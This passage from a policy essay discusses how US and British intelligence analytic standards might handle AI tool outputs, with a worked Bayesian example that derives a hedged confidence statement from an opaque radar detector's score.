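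Directive 505 still seems to be in force, since ODNI included it in its list of directives in mid-July 2026. But in June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". Directive 505 relies on that memorandum and its companion framework for its impact assessments and its minimum practices for managing risk. Its other duties, such as labelling and testing, should still apply, because the new memorandum does not mention the directive. The new memorandum does require agencies to revise their AI policies and review them every year.

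A replacement may emphasise speed. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the office was developing new policy and standards to increase the agencies' use of AI. There would still be some duty to have rules after any revision, because a federal law, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, obliges the director to keep policies on that use up to date.

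Two parts of the White House memorandum could make confidence ratings easier to defend. First, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, a supplier could no longer replace a model without warning and leave analysts relying on the old version's record. Second, the memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Standard tests would let an analyst compare two suppliers' detectors, although the memorandum allows for classified versions. Analysts still could not determine from test results alone how to word a confidence statement.

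### Proposals to change the analytic standards

McMahon argues that ODNI should address AI in Directive 203 itself, by adding a passage to the requirement that analysts be objective. The passage would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, the evidence for it and their confidence in the result.

The paper also describes what a tool would have to do for analysts using it to meet two of the existing standards. In one example, a tool summarises a report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. The tool should give those facts before describing the driving as evasive, and should cite a source for treating such behaviour as a sign of evasion. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. An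 analyst could then check each step and would depend less on the model.

McMahon's amendment would make it clear that the analyst is responsible, but it would not specify how much to lower a rating. It also covers a narrow set of models, because McMahon deliberately limits it to assessments and judgments and leaves out the large amounts of data that machine learning has already processed. It would therefore not cover the launcher detector or the translation program, even when a judgment depends entirely on them. McMahon also concedes that analysts may not know that an AI tool helped produce the findings they use.

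A broader option is to add a rule to the directive's standard on uncertainty. The rule could require analysts to disclose when a major judgment would change if one model's output were removed, and to describe that model's record on similar cases. It would apply to any kind of model, and reviewers could check the facts that analysts disclose.

Other proposals concern the process more than the wording. McMahon recommends a permanent working group on AI and the analytic standards. McMahon also recommends a "pre-mortem", in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool in a crisis and another works out how it could cause an intelligence failure. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards should also cover the data an AI system received, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. It warns that high-quality visuals can convey more certainty than the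 intelligence supports, and suggests showing uncertainty and confidence on dashboards and maps.

In Britain, Hughes and colleagues recommended in April 2024 that PHIA write guidance on uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence. The guidance would set standard terms for a model's limitations and a threshold for telling decision makers that analysts had used AI. PHIA's guidance on uncertainty, published eleven months later, does not mention AI. British agencies may have internal rules, but the public guidance does not cover how an analyst should treat a detector's score.

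### A worked case

On Monday night a radar satellite passes over the clearings near the Freedonian border. Nobody in the office can read radar images, and the supplier will not disclose how its detector works. The detector flags an object under netting in one clearing and gives it a score of 97.3%. The minister wants to know whether Sylvania has a launcher there.

The analyst first checks the model's test results, which show that its scores were accurate on a set of images half of which contained a launcher. A score of 97.3% therefore multiplies the odds by 36. Before seeing the result, a colleague had estimated the likelihood from other evidence. During earlier alerts, Sylvania put launchers in about one in five of the clearings near its bases, so q is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 36 gives odds of 9 to 1, so p is 90%.

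The 20% already reflects the clearing's position near a base, so that position must not count again through the detector. The analyst reruns the detector without the coordinates and gets the same score, which suggests that the detector responded to the object.

The next adjustment is for the chance that the output is uninformative. The office has followed up 18 earlier searches in similar winter conditions. The detector worked in 17, but in one, after heavy snow, its alerts bore no relation to the launchers that people later found. Adding one imaginary search to each count, as in the launcher example, gives an average e of 2 in 20, or 10%. The middle 90% of the curve runs from 2% to 23%. In the failed search, the detector raised alerts about as often as usual, so Monday's alert is not a sign of failure. Allowing for the average 10% chance of failure lowers the likelihood to 83%.

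The detector could also be wrong while working properly, because Sylvania may have put a decoy in the clearing. A camouflage specialist puts the chance of a decoy at 5% and would not be surprised by anything from 0% to 15%. If the object is a decoy, the clearing holds no launcher, so the analyst multiplies 83% by 95%.

| Stage | Likelihood of a launcher |
|---|---|
| Detector's score | 97% |
| After allowing for how rare launchers are | 90% |
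| After allowing for an uninformative output | 83% |
| After allowing for a decoy | 79% |

The confidence depends on how much these doubts could change the likelihood. The likelihood is 89% if both doubts are at the smallest values the analyst can defend, and 63% if both are at the largest. That 26-point range means moderate confidence under the width rule. The removal test is a further reason for caution, because the likelihood would drop to 20% without the detector. The rising ceiling would also limit confidence to moderate, because the detector has already failed in one comparable search.

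An American product could then read:

> A Sylvanian missile launcher was probably in the clearing on Monday night. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. It depends on one radar detector whose workings we cannot inspect, and without it we would put the chance at about one in five. The detector worked in 17 of 18 similar searches and failed once, after heavy snow. The object could also be a decoy. Our estimate already allows for both problems. A drone could photograph the clearing on Wednesday, which would probably settle the question.

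A British analyst with the same estimate would have no exact term for it, because 79% falls in a gap on the Yardstick and the nearest term is "highly likely". A minister who compared the two reports might think the British analyst had better evidence, even though the AnCR would be moderate and the reasons the same.

Suppose that on Tuesday an agent who knows nothing about the alert reports seeing a real launcher up close. The agency thinks such a report is five times as likely if a launcher is there as if it is not, and has no sign that Sylvania controls the agent. The likelihood rises from 79% to just under 95%, which is "very likely" on the American scale. The defensible range shrinks from 26 points to about 8 (90% to 98%), so the width rule now allows high confidence. Without the detector, the agent's report would raise the estimate from 20% to only 56%. The new statement should therefore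 explain that "very likely" requires both the agent's report and the detector.
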